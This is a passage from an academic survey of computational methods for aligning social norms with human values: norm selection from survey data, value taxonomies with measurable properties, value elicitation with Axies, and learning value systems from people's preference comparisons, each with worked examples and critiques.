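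The choice also depends on the relevance numbers, which the ranking of the values doesn't determine. Suppose civility has a relevance of R and timeliness of 1. The three candidates score 0.4R - 0.5, 0.5R - 1 and 1 - R. If R is between 1 and 1.25, all three scores are negative and having no norm is best. From 1.25 to 5, the duty to clean up rubbish in one's way scores highest, and above 5 the duty to clean up everything does. All three results are consistent with ranking civility first. Serramia and colleagues say there is no universal relevance function. By adding up scores again, they also bring back the problem they criticised in 2020, since three norms that each fully promote timeliness could outweigh one that fully promotes civility.

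The optimisation is otherwise simpler than in 2018. It adds up the scores of the chosen norms and excludes incompatible pairs and pairs in which one norm generalises the other. Without such pairs, the best system would consist of every norm with a positive score, so finding it would not require a solver.

This reply partly answers the objection. Permissions, obligations and prohibitions of the same action now have consistent degrees, and an authority can ask people about actions, which is easier than asking how far a norm promotes a value. But somebody still has to supply the judgements, and the method doesn't require evidence for them.

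The consistency requirement is also too strict for some values. Under it, if permitting an action promotes a value, obliging people to do it cannot demote that value. This is wrong for personal freedom, because letting people attend religious services promotes their freedom but forcing them to attend demotes it.

### Adoption and divorce in three countries

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with the 2017 European Values Study, a survey of citizens' attitudes. The values are religion and permissiveness. The candidate norms permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified.

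Like Lera-Leri and colleagues, they set the relevance of religion to the share of respondents who consider it important, and give permissiveness the rest. For each value's judgement of an action, they use the average opinion of the corresponding group, converted to a scale from -1 to 1. They assume that omitting an action is as bad as performing it is good, and set k to 1. The degree for a permission is then simply the group's average opinion, and a prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign:

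| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, religious respondents | 0.44 | -0.64 | -0.09 |
| Adoption, other respondents | 0.61 | -0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, religious respondents | 0.56 | -0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, other respondents | 0.76 | -0.18 | 0.32 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | -0.62 | 0.07 |
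| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | -0.29 | 0.25 |

For Sweden, permitting adoption scores 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The method recommends both permissions for Sweden and the Czech Republic, and both prohibitions for Albania.

The calculation weights each group's average opinion by the group's size, which gives the average opinion of all respondents. The two values therefore have no effect on the result, and averaging everyone's answers about adoption and divorce without asking about religion would give the same recommendations. The study shows that the method runs on real data, but it tests only whether the average respondent approves.

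The choice of norms in Serramia and colleagues' study depends almost entirely on the judgements, although they conclude that it is sensitive to the value system. In Sweden and Albania, both groups lean the same way on both questions, so no weighting of the two values could change the recommendation. Only the Czech result on adoption could change, and only if religion's relevance were above 0.57 instead of its actual 0.22.

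The survey questions also only loosely match the judgements the study uses them for. The one about adoption asks whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The answer is a belief about how adopted children will fare, but the study treats it as a judgement about adoption by these couples.

Serramia and colleagues leave obligations off the candidate list because these do not seem reasonable here, but the omission hides another weakness. A duty to divorce whenever divorce is justified would have scored 0.70 in Sweden, the same as the permission to divorce, and with k below 1 it would have scored higher.

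### Where acts and outcomes come apart

Montes and Sierra call the approach implicitly deontological, while Serramia and colleagues list its inherently utilitarian character as one of its limitations. Each label fits part of the method. The judgements can concern acts themselves, but the program then adds them up, so a gain for one value can offset a violation of another. Someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their benefits would want to remove the corresponding norms from the list before the program runs.

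Judged promotion works best when the act itself is harmful. Suppose a rule lets the police secretly read private letters, and nobody ever finds out. A simulation that tracks crime and wealth might show a small improvement, but a judgement function can record that reading other people's letters is blameworthy with respect to privacy, without modelling the consequences.

Outcome scoring can also express this objection if the state includes a record of whether anyone has read a person's letters, just as a record of past accidents helped with the self-driving car. The designer of the simulation then has to decide how bad it is to have one's letters read, which is the same judgement a panel makes when it judges the act. But the designer has to remember to add the record, while the panel faces the question directly.

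Effects that depend on how people respond to a norm are harder to capture with judged promotion. A promotion function assigns a single degree to the ban on defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, whether both players obey it or only one does. The norms in these lists also don't include penalties or detection rates, so a ban with a trivial fine scores the same as one with a prison sentence.

An authority could enter each version of a norm as a separate candidate, but this soon becomes impractical. A hundred possible tax rates form 4,950 mutually exclusive pairs, and the panel would have to judge every rate. Montes and Sierra's parametric norms avoid this problem.

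Fixed degrees of promotion also fail when norms interact. In the invented town with a litter problem, patrols alone raised the score by 0.1, a fine alone didn't change it, and both together raised it by 0.6. Fixed degrees can't reproduce this, because they would add up to only 0.1 for both norms. The authority could list "patrols and a fine" as a single candidate, but it would first have to notice that the two work together.

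Even a perfect simulator could not supply the missing degrees of promotion, because a norm's effect depends on which other norms are in force. A norm's Shapley value would not work as its degree either, because it can be zero even for an indispensable norm such as tax collection.

Outcome scoring can also miss objectionable norms. The fairness rules in the tax society scored well even though they took 66% of the wealth of everyone in the richest group to punish a few evaders. A panel asked to judge that penalty would probably have objected immediately.

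An authority with the means could therefore score its candidate norms by both panel judgement and simulation, and look closely at those on which the results differ. If a norm has a high judged degree but a poor simulated outcome, the panel may have overlooked a side effect, or the simulated behaviour may differ from how real people would act. If a norm does well in the simulation but the panel condemns it, the measure probably leaves out something people care about.

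## Turning abstract values into measurable properties

To fix a measure that leaves out something people care about, someone has to define more precisely what the value requires in that setting. Montes and Sierra gave each value in the tax society a single formula. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) propose a structure that also records how people get from the name of a value to a formula. Different communities can then share a value but test for it in different ways.

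### A taxonomy that ends in tests

One example is uHelp, an app for finding people to help with everyday tasks, such as covering a shift at work or lending chairs for a party. In design meetings, potential users named fairness as an important value. A community of single mothers took it to mean balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer any. This meaning did not suit a community that supports older people, who mostly ask for help rather than offer it. There, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

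Osman and d'Inverno put both meanings into one value taxonomy, (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes, E is a set of links from general nodes to more specific ones, and I gives the nodes their importance. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness". Others are properties, which a computer can check in a given state of the world. Properties always stand at the bottom:

| Concept under fairness | Property |
|---|---|
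| Balanced give and take | p₁: members offer help at least as often as they ask for it |
| Balanced give and take | p₂: members actually help at least as often as they ask for it |
| Balanced division of labour | p₃: volunteers do roughly equal numbers of tasks |
| Fair reward | None yet |

A label can belong under several others. Equal treatment, for example, is a form of both equality and social justice. A property can also concern an action rather than its result, as in a rule that nobody may lie, so users of the framework don't have to judge by outcomes alone.

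Importance runs from -1, for something people oppose, to 1. Few people want to rate every node, so they rate some and a program fills in the rest. It sets each concept's importance to an average of the importance of its children, the nodes directly below it. A concept can therefore never matter more than its most important child or less than its least important one.

Averaging can lower a value's importance when people start to care about another aspect of it. Suppose fairness has two concepts below it, with importance 0.8 and 0.7, which gives fairness 0.75. If the community also starts to care a little about fair reward, at 0.1, the importance of fairness drops to 0.53. This does not distort the alignment score, which uses only the importance of the properties. Osman and d'Inverno accept that a machine may need only the properties, and keep the upper levels mainly for the people who have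 to discuss them.

A new context changes the importance of the nodes but not the nodes or links themselves. In the example, the community that supports older people gives p₃ an importance of 0.9 and the other two properties 0. After seeing the extended taxonomy, the single mothers like the idea of dividing work evenly and settle on 0.8 for p₁, 0 for p₂ and 0.7 for p₃. Schwartz holds that values apply across situations. Here the word "fairness" applies across situations, but its meaning can differ between communities.

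The alignment of a community's behaviour with the value is

A = (sum of importance × degree of satisfaction over all properties) / (number of properties)

The program can also evaluate a society's behaviour under a normative system by checking the properties in the states the norms lead to. A can therefore serve as the value semantics in a search for better norms.

### The same favours under two meanings of fairness

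In a hypothetical group of ten people, four are volunteers and six are older people who only ask for help. Only the volunteers offer help at least as often as they ask for it, so we can set the satisfaction of p₁ to 0.4.

For p₃, Osman and d'Inverno measure the difference Δ between the actual division of tasks and an equal one, and choose a tolerance ε. Satisfaction is 1 - Δ/ε if Δ is below the tolerance. Above it, satisfaction falls from 0 to -1, reaching -1 at the most unequal division possible. In this example, Δ is the share of tasks that would have to change hands to make the division equal, and ε is 0.25. In the first month, the volunteers do 6, 5, 5 and 4 tasks. One task in twenty would have to change hands, so Δ is 0.05 and satisfaction is 0.8.

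In the second month, the app starts sending requests to whoever lives nearest, and the volunteers do 9, 5, 3 and 3 tasks. Now Δ is 0.2 and the satisfaction of p₃ drops to 0.2:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Give and take (p₁) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Division of labour (p₃) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fairness, as the single mothers see it | (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8)/2 = 0.44 | (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2)/2 = 0.23 |
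| Fairness, as the older people's community sees it | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

The fall of 0.6 in one property lowers the fairness score by 0.6 × 0.7/2 = 0.21 in the first reading and by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in the second. The new rule for sending out requests therefore reduces fairness in both readings, but by more than twice as much in the second, which counts only an even division of labour.

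The two communities' scores are not comparable, because each mixes how fair the group is with how much it cares about fairness. Even if every property were perfectly satisfied, the single mothers would score only 0.75 and the other community 0.9. The published example is similarly limited, since satisfactions of 0.5 and 0.9 with importances of 1 and 0.5 give 0.475 out of a possible 0.75.

Another problem with dividing by the number of properties is that leaving irrelevant properties in a taxonomy changes the score. Osman and d'Inverno treat removing irrelevant branches as an optional step that makes a taxonomy easier to read. But if p₂ stays in the single mothers' taxonomy with an importance of 0, the formula divides by three instead of two, and the first month's score drops from 0.44 to 0.29. Dividing by the total importance (or the total of its absolute values, if some are negative) would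 solve both problems. The first month would then score 0.59 and 0.80, with or without the irrelevant properties.

The paper's formula for p₁ also contains a slip. It divides requests for help by offers and assigns higher satisfaction to higher ratios. A member who asks for help ten times and offers it once would score well, and one who offers help and never asks would get -1, the lowest score. The single mothers wanted the opposite, so the formula should divide offers by requests.

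### Finding the values in what people write

The taxonomy needs values at the top. In their work with doctors and firefighters, Osman and d'Inverno took these from the institutions, while the uHelp values came out of conversations with users. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *Axies*, offer a method for contexts where thousands of people have written down their opinions. It combines human readers, called annotators, with language processing:

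1. A language model turns every opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Each annotator reads opinions one at a time and notes the values behind them, with keywords. The program always picks the opinion least similar to those the group has already seen and to the values the annotator has already noted.
3. An annotator stops when a long run of opinions adds nothing new.
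4. The group combines its lists. The program presents the two most similar values first, and the annotators merge them, reword them or leave them as they are.
5. The group writes a goal for each value that says what holding it means.

Liscio and colleagues tried this on two Dutch consultations from spring 2020, in which people chose between policy options and could explain their choice. The consultation on lifting Covid-19 restrictions produced 59,461 opinions, and the other produced 3,221 on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, the municipality whose residents' value rankings Lera-Leri and colleagues later combined. One participant in the Covid consultation wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again, arguing that loneliness and isolation kill more people than the virus. This opinion fits the value of mental health, which one group described with the keywords loneliness, quality of life and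 stress.

Two groups of three values researchers applied the method to both consultations. Each researcher spent a little over an hour per consultation reading alone, and each group then spent about two hours merging its lists. The groups ended up with 11 and 9 values for Covid and 14 and 13 for energy. Even at ten seconds per opinion, an annotator could have read only about 400 of the Covid opinions, less than 1% of the total. The lists therefore depend heavily on how the program picks opinions. Liscio and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the method with a version that doesn't use language processing.

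Another 54 people evaluated the lists. Two graduate students with a background in policy rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. Without knowing which list a value came from, they rated the Covid values much higher for Covid policy than for energy policy, and the energy values much higher for energy policy than for Covid policy. The other 52 were crowd workers, who rated the clarity of the values at an average of 4.4 out of 5 for Covid and 4.1 for energy. The least clear value was "distrust", which one group had defined as the view that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf.

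The evidence that different annotators find the same values is weaker. Crowd workers labelled 100 opinions per consultation with the values from both groups' lists, and Liscio and colleagues compared the sets of opinions that received each label. They call the lists consistent because every value shares at least one opinion with some value on the other list. But two values that were each assigned to ten of the 100 opinions would share one opinion on average even if the workers had assigned both labels at random.

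The names in the two energy lists overlap, as with "landscape preservation" in one and "nature and landscape" in the other. They also differ in ways that would matter to somebody scoring norms. One list includes sustainability but not a free market economy, while the other does the reverse. One group split what the other called fairness mainly into equal opportunities and regional benefits.

### General values against context-specific ones

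This effort would be unnecessary if a general list of values worked equally well. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio and colleagues (2022) therefore compared the Axies lists with Schwartz's ten basic values. The 80 participants were the same six annotators and two policy students, plus 72 crowd workers, 52 of whom had taken part in the earlier study.

The table gives the size of each difference as Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a randomly chosen result from the Axies side is higher than one from the Schwartz side, minus the probability that it is lower. It runs from -1 to 1, and a positive number favours the Axies values:

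| Axies values compared with Schwartz's | Covid | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for policy in that context | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Clarity | -0.37 (not significant) | -0.74 |
| Number of labels per opinion | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Agreement between people labelling the same opinion | 0.43 | 0.39 |

When people read values in a list, they find Schwartz's easier to understand than context-specific ones, probably because he refined his over many years. But when people identify the values behind an opinion, they agree more often if they use context-specific values. With Schwartz's list, average agreement was poor, and only two of the ten values reached a fair level. For energy policy, the students considered Schwartz's values no more useful than those found for Covid.

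The advantage in the number of labels is harder to interpret for energy, because the Axies lists had 13 and 14 values and Schwartz's had ten. For Covid, the two Axies lists averaged ten values, so list length cannot explain the difference. The usefulness ratings came from only two people and were not very stable. In 2021 the students rated "care" below 3 out of 5 for Covid policy. When they rated the values again for the later paper, "control" fell below 3 and "care" did not. The overall pattern is strong enough that it holds despite this, but the rating of any single value is not reliable.

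The annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. The opinions came from residents, and *What Values should an Agent Align with?* warns that the resulting list may not cover the values of other groups, such as healthcare providers. Later work has automated much of the search for values, but its results also depend on whose words it uses. *Values in the Wild* (2025) extracted 3,307 values that the AI model Claude expressed in conversations with users. Practical and intellectual values dominate its taxonomy. One of them is "logical coherence", which few lists of human values include. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) repeats a warning from research on machine moral judgement that such methods can reproduce cultural and social biases in the data, and calls for checks on the results.

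None of these lists can be used to score a norm yet. For example, Axies defines economic prosperity as being able to pay for what you need, but it doesn't give an income or a list of needs that a program could check. In the taxonomy's terms, it supplies labels, and the properties still have to be defined.

### Agreement on the word, disagreement on the test

This arrangement leaves some moral decisions to engineers. Osman and d'Inverno say that the people concerned discuss and agree on the abstract concepts, while engineers define the properties. Yet much of the disagreement is about the properties. The volunteers in the invented group could all agree that fairness means dividing tasks evenly, and still disagree on how uneven the division may be. The second month's division of 9, 5, 3 and 3 tasks has a satisfaction of 0.2 with a tolerance of 0.25, but -0.15 with a tolerance of 0.1. An engineer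 who picks the tolerance therefore also decides whether the volunteer with nine tasks has a legitimate complaint.

A list of properties can also leave out what matters. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp starts with p₂, which counts only the help members actually give. Some members volunteer but nobody chooses them, so the system stops them from asking for help. The community then adds p₁, which counts offers. This fixes the injustice but creates a loophole, because members can offer help when they know nobody will need it. Neither property distinguishes lending a chair from looking after a child for a day. p₃ is fully satisfied even if each volunteer does one task a month and fifty requests go unanswered.

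The main answer to these objections is that a written definition can be inspected and changed. Someone can dispute a tolerance of 0.25, whereas a designer's promise to respect fairness contains nothing so specific to dispute. Similarly, anyone who compares the formula for p₁ with its description can find that the fraction is reversed. But users of a mutual-help app will rarely read its formulas. They would be more likely to notice a bad definition if the designer showed them how it scores a few familiar cases, such as a member who only asks for help.

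User studies go further by having the people concerned judge such cases. Osman describes a study with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on the four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice. Doctors receive descriptions of a patient's condition, a treatment and the condition afterwards, and mark which principles the treatment promotes, demotes or leaves unaffected. An algorithm then looks for formulas that fit their answers. The definitions therefore come from doctors instead of engineers. It would also be useful to know how patients judge the same cases, especially for autonomy.

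When people judge differently, they need a way to agree. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that uHelp users could vote and that a hospital could let an elected board of doctors decide. Osman also mentions argumentation and negotiation. One example of the framework uses the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues to combine the importance that three single mothers with different taxonomies give to each property. How a group agrees on a taxonomy in general is left to future work.

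Combining importance in this way can settle how much give and take matters relative to an even division of labour, but not how strict the test for either should be, because the tolerance is part of a property and is not given an importance of its own. A community could get around this by entering a strict and a lenient version of p₃ as separate properties and letting members weight them. The members, rather than the engineer, would then decide how strict the test should be, though only among the versions listed.

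## Learning what a value means from people's comparisons

Designers or engineers wrote the formulas for almost every measure so far. In 2022, Montes and Sierra named automatic grounding as a task for future work. Andrés Holgado-Sánchez, Holger Billhardt, Alberto Fernández and Sascha Ossowski propose a way to do it in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People compare pairs of examples, such as two car journeys, and a program looks for a function that reproduces their judgements. The method starts from a list of value names, which Axies, for example, could supply.

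### What a value means and how much it weighs

The options people compare can be routes, actions or the outcomes of a government policy. A value alignment function gives each option a number for how far it promotes one value. A grounding function is a list of these functions, one per value. It serves the same purpose as a value semantics, but its numbers don't have to lie between -1 and 1. A person's value system is her ranking of the options, with ties allowed, when she takes all the values into account. Other researchers use "value system" to mean the weights on the values, but here the weights are only a way to produce the ranking.

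In the running example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | -1.8 | -2.0 | -5.6 |
| Motorway | -2.1 | -1.2 | -5.4 |

She prefers the motorway, although the city route is more efficient and efficiency matters more to her. But "twice the weight" means little unless we know the units. If we measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would be -1.0 and -0.6. With the same weights, the city route would then have the higher total score, -4.6 compared with -4.8.

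The program therefore has to learn both the grounding function, which Holgado-Sánchez and his co-authors assume everyone shares, and the weights, which differ from person to person. The researchers also assume that people choose by their values and consider other things only to break ties.

A path's score for a value is the sum of its steps' scores (the article calls a path a "trajectory"). Like an average, a sum counts harm along the way but can hide a single disaster.

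### From comparisons to a function

The program learns each value's meaning with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns a difference in scores into a preference:

p = exp(A(e)) / [exp(A(e)) + exp(A(e′))]

A(e) and A(e′) are the scores of two options for one value. On sustainability, the motorway leads the city route by 0.8, so p = 1/(1 + exp(-0.8)) = 0.69. Usually p is the probability that a person picks the first option. Here it is a degree of preference, where 0.5 is a tie and a number near 1 means that the first option is far better. Learning then takes four steps:

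1. A person compares two trajectories with respect to one value and gives a degree of preference y between 0 and 1.
2. A neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers, scores both trajectories, and the formula turns the difference into a prediction p.
3. The program calculates the loss, -[y ln p + (1 - y) ln(1 - p)], which is lowest when p equals y.
4. It adjusts the network slightly to reduce the average loss, and returns to the second step.

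If a person gives the motorway a degree of 0.69, the loss for three possible networks is:

| Motorway's lead according to the network | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.619 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.787 |

The last network scores the right option higher but overstates its lead, and gets the highest loss. The size of the lead matters because the program later adds up the scores for different values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong if the sizes of the differences are left open. Suppose option A scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, option B scores 0 and 1, and a person prefers A to B and B to a third option, C. C could score 0.3 on both values, or 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second, and the three options would rank the same on each value. If C scores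 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A, B and C totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which matches the person's order. If C scores 0.3 and 0.7, its total always lies between those of A and B, so no weights can put it last.

People may find it hard to state a degree of preference. The journal article suggests that they could instead rate each trajectory on a scale, and that the program could use these ratings as the scores in the formula. If one trajectory is rated one point higher than another, the degree of preference is 0.73, and if it is rated two points higher, the degree is 0.88. The scale would have to be the same for every value, since a ten-point scale for safety and a five-point scale for comfort would inflate the differences in safety.

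Even perfect training determines a value's scores only up to an added constant, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. The sign of a learned score therefore has no meaning, as with the change scores for the self-driving car.

The guarantee also covers only trajectories that appear in the comparisons, unless the true function is a weighted sum of known features. In that case, with three features, comparisons among four well-chosen trajectories are enough in principle. But a designer rarely knows whether the true function has this form.

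### Inferring the weights from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's rewards from her actions, on the assumption that she acts to collect as much reward as possible. Usually, many different rewards would explain the same actions. If someone always picks a from the options a, b and c, for example, we can't tell whether she prefers b to c. The journal article therefore uses comparisons to learn what the values mean, and inverse reinforcement learning only to find their weights.

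The program starts with initial weights and works out how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often this agent takes each action in each state with how often the real person does, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. For example, if the two weights add up to 1 and the driver takes the motorway, her weight for efficiency must be below 0.73. Each further choice can narrow this range.

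The method represents norms only through their effects in the model of the world, such as punishment for breaking them. Leaving a penalty out of the model would distort the weights. Suppose a worker pays her tax only because the fine for evasion is high. If the model doesn't include the fine, inverse reinforcement learning will attribute her honesty to her values.

### Accuracy in two simulated worlds

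The experiments in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* test whether the program can recover hand-written functions that define the true meaning of each value. These functions also generate all the comparisons, so the experiments involve no human judgements.

One world is a burning building with 400 states, where a firefighter has five possible actions. Its values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at any cost). Evacuating people serves proximity, but may be unprofessional if the fire is fierce and the firefighter knows little about the building. The other is a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, and its values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

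The program learned from 10,000 comparisons per value for the fire and 7,000 for the roads. On 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, the learned functions, combined with the true weights, gave the right preference at least 98.7% of the time for the fire and every time for the roads. The perfect result is less impressive because the network received fuel use, a discomfort cost and travel time as inputs, and each value was just the negative of one of these.

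For the firefighters, the inferred weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones. On the roads they could be far off:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inferred weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The inferred weights still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences. Fast roads also save fuel in this model, so drivers who care about fuel choose much the same routes as drivers who care about time, and an observer can't tell from their behaviour which one they care about.

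A new norm could score differently under the true and inferred weights. Suppose a speed limit raises the sustainability score by 1, lowers the efficiency score by 0.3 and leaves comfort unchanged. This change scores -0.20 under the driver's true weights but +0.01 under the inferred weights. A designer who relied on the inferred weights would expect her to approve of the speed limit, when in fact she opposes it.

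The test of the weights was also easier than a real application, because the program could use the agents' exact decision rules. With real people, it would have only a sample of their behaviour. The article does not compare the method with any alternatives.

### Groups with different value systems

A society rarely has a single set of weights. The 2025 paper therefore divides people into groups, each with its own weights, while everyone shares the same grounding function. It judges the result by three measures:

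- Coherence is the share of people's comparisons on single values that the grounding function reproduces.
- Representativeness is the share of each person's own choices that the group's weights reproduce, averaged over people.
- Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups disagree about a pair of options.

The program puts each person in the group whose weights best fit her choices, adjusts the weights and the grounding function, and repeats. Occasional random changes help it escape poor groupings. It prioritizes coherence so that it doesn't change what a value means just to explain more choices.

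This is the only one of the three papers that uses human choices. In a Swiss survey, 388 travellers each chose nine times between two train connections that differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used rules, rather than asking the travellers, to decide which connection was more comfortable. A connection with fewer changes and a shorter interval counted as more comfortable. Perfect coherence here means that the network reproduced these rules.

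They tried several versions, which show how much accuracy the fixed meanings cost:

| Model | Choices reproduced | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| One group, meanings learned before weights | 75.0% | 100% |
| One group, meanings and weights learned together | 80.7% | 100% |
| Three groups, meanings and weights learned together | 84.5% | 100% |
| One group, no priority for coherence | 89.5% | Time 64%, cost 90%, comfort 95% |
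| One group, no values | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

The three groups make sense. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Business trips made up 23% of the group that cared about time and 9% of the whole sample, although the program had no information about the purpose of any trip.

The last row casts some doubt on the grouping, because a single function for all 388 travellers fits better than three value systems do. Much of what looks like disagreement about values could come from the restricted form of the model. But that function has roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers for 3,492 choices, so it may have memorised many of them. A test on choices held back from training would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't describe one.

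The meaning of comfort is also less fixed than 100% coherence suggests. For one group, the program gave comfort 99% of the weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect this happened because in 28% of cases neither connection was better on both changes and interval. The rule set no preference in those cases, so the network could learn whatever preference explained the travellers' choices. The function labelled "comfort" may therefore partly measure price or speed.

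### When a good fit leads to bad behaviour

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the grouping to sequences of actions. Their program also learns a policy for each group, a rule for choosing actions that serves the group's weighted values.

The people are again simulated. There are 15 firefighters with five different value systems, and 28 drivers with fourteen, who care about reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The new method, SVSL-P, keeps asking for comparisons while it learns how to act. Its rivals are SVSL, which is the 2025 method with a fixed set of comparisons, and PbMORL, an existing method that asks further questions but doesn't form groups by itself. The averages over ten runs were:

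| World | Method | Representativeness | Coherence, averaged over values | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | SVSL | 91.5% | 86% | 46.7 |
| Fire | PbMORL | 92.2% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Fire | SVSL-P | 96.8% | 96% | 0.2 |
| Car | SVSL | 77.1% | 70% | 18.6 |
| Car | PbMORL | 89.0% | 76% | 1.8 |
| Car | SVSL-P | 90.8% | 84% | 1.5 |

The last column gives the most that anyone, whatever their weights, would lose by using the groups' learned policies instead of policies trained on the true functions. For the fire, SVSL reproduced more than 91% of people's choices, nearly as many as PbMORL, but its policies were useless. Its loss of 46.7 means a total of around -40, and the lowest possible total is -50, since a run has at most 50 steps, each graded between -1 and 1.

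Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that the functions SVSL learned did not generalise to the dynamics of these worlds. The fixed comparisons covered trajectories from competent agents and random behaviour. An agent that maximises a learned function can end up in situations none of those trajectories reached, where the function may be badly wrong. SVSL-P corrects this by asking people about the trajectories its own policies produce.

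In the fire world, fewer than half of the method's groups had a policy that exactly matched one of the best possible ones, and some groups had the same policy even though their weights differed. The method also found only four to six groups among the drivers' fourteen value systems.

The larger obstacle is the number of questions. In the fire world, the program asks 11 agents about 300 pairs every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That makes 1.32 million answers, or 88,000 for each of the 15 firefighters. At ten seconds per answer, a real firefighter would need about 244 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say real applications will need fewer questions.

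### What a norm search would need

None of the three papers searches for norms, although the society paper mentions norm selection as a use for models of values. People can compare the outcomes of policies, so in principle a program could learn from their comparisons to grade the final states of the tax society, and the learned function could simply replace the Gini formula in Montes and Sierra's score. We can only infer how well this would work from the results above.

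Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point, so we could no longer combine two values by taking their product or minimum. Suppose one tax system scores 0.6 for both equality and fairness, and another scores 0.9 for equality and 0.2 for fairness. The first has the higher product, 0.36 against 0.18. But if we add 1 to both fairness scores, which fits the comparisons equally well, the second has the higher product, 1.08 against 0.96. Adding 1 doesn't change how the systems compare by weighted sum or by dominance.

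People also have to agree on what the value means. The papers acknowledge this condition, giving medicine as a field where such agreement exists and accepting that a multicultural society may lack it. The formula makes disagreement hard to notice. If 60% of people find one outcome much fairer than another and 40% find it much less fair, the best prediction is about 0.6, which corresponds to a lead of 0.4. The prediction is the same if everyone finds the first outcome slightly fairer. Coherence is 60% in the first case and 100% in the second, so a designer should measure it for each community and learn separate functions where it is low. For uHelp, the single mothers and the community that supports older people would each need their own function for fairness.

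The comparisons must cover the states that new norms would create. The papers offer no guarantee for unseen trajectories in general, and people's present behaviour shows only what happens under present rules. A designer could simulate random normative systems, like the hundred that start the genetic search, and ask people to compare the results. The descriptions would have to include every fact that might matter. For example, if people see only the average wealth of each group, they can't object that the evaders have become rich.

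Finally, someone must check that the search has not exploited errors in the learned function. This is the proxy problem from the tax society, made harder because nobody can read the formula. High average accuracy does not prevent it. If a search scores 50,000 candidates and the function greatly overrates 1% of them, 500 bad systems will have inflated scores, and the search will probably return one of them.

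The remedy in the society paper could be adapted to norms. After each search, people compare the winning system's outcomes with those of other candidates, the program learns from their answers, and the search runs again. The designer stops when people's judgements of the winners match the function's predictions. Ten searches with 50 comparisons each would take only 500 answers, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.
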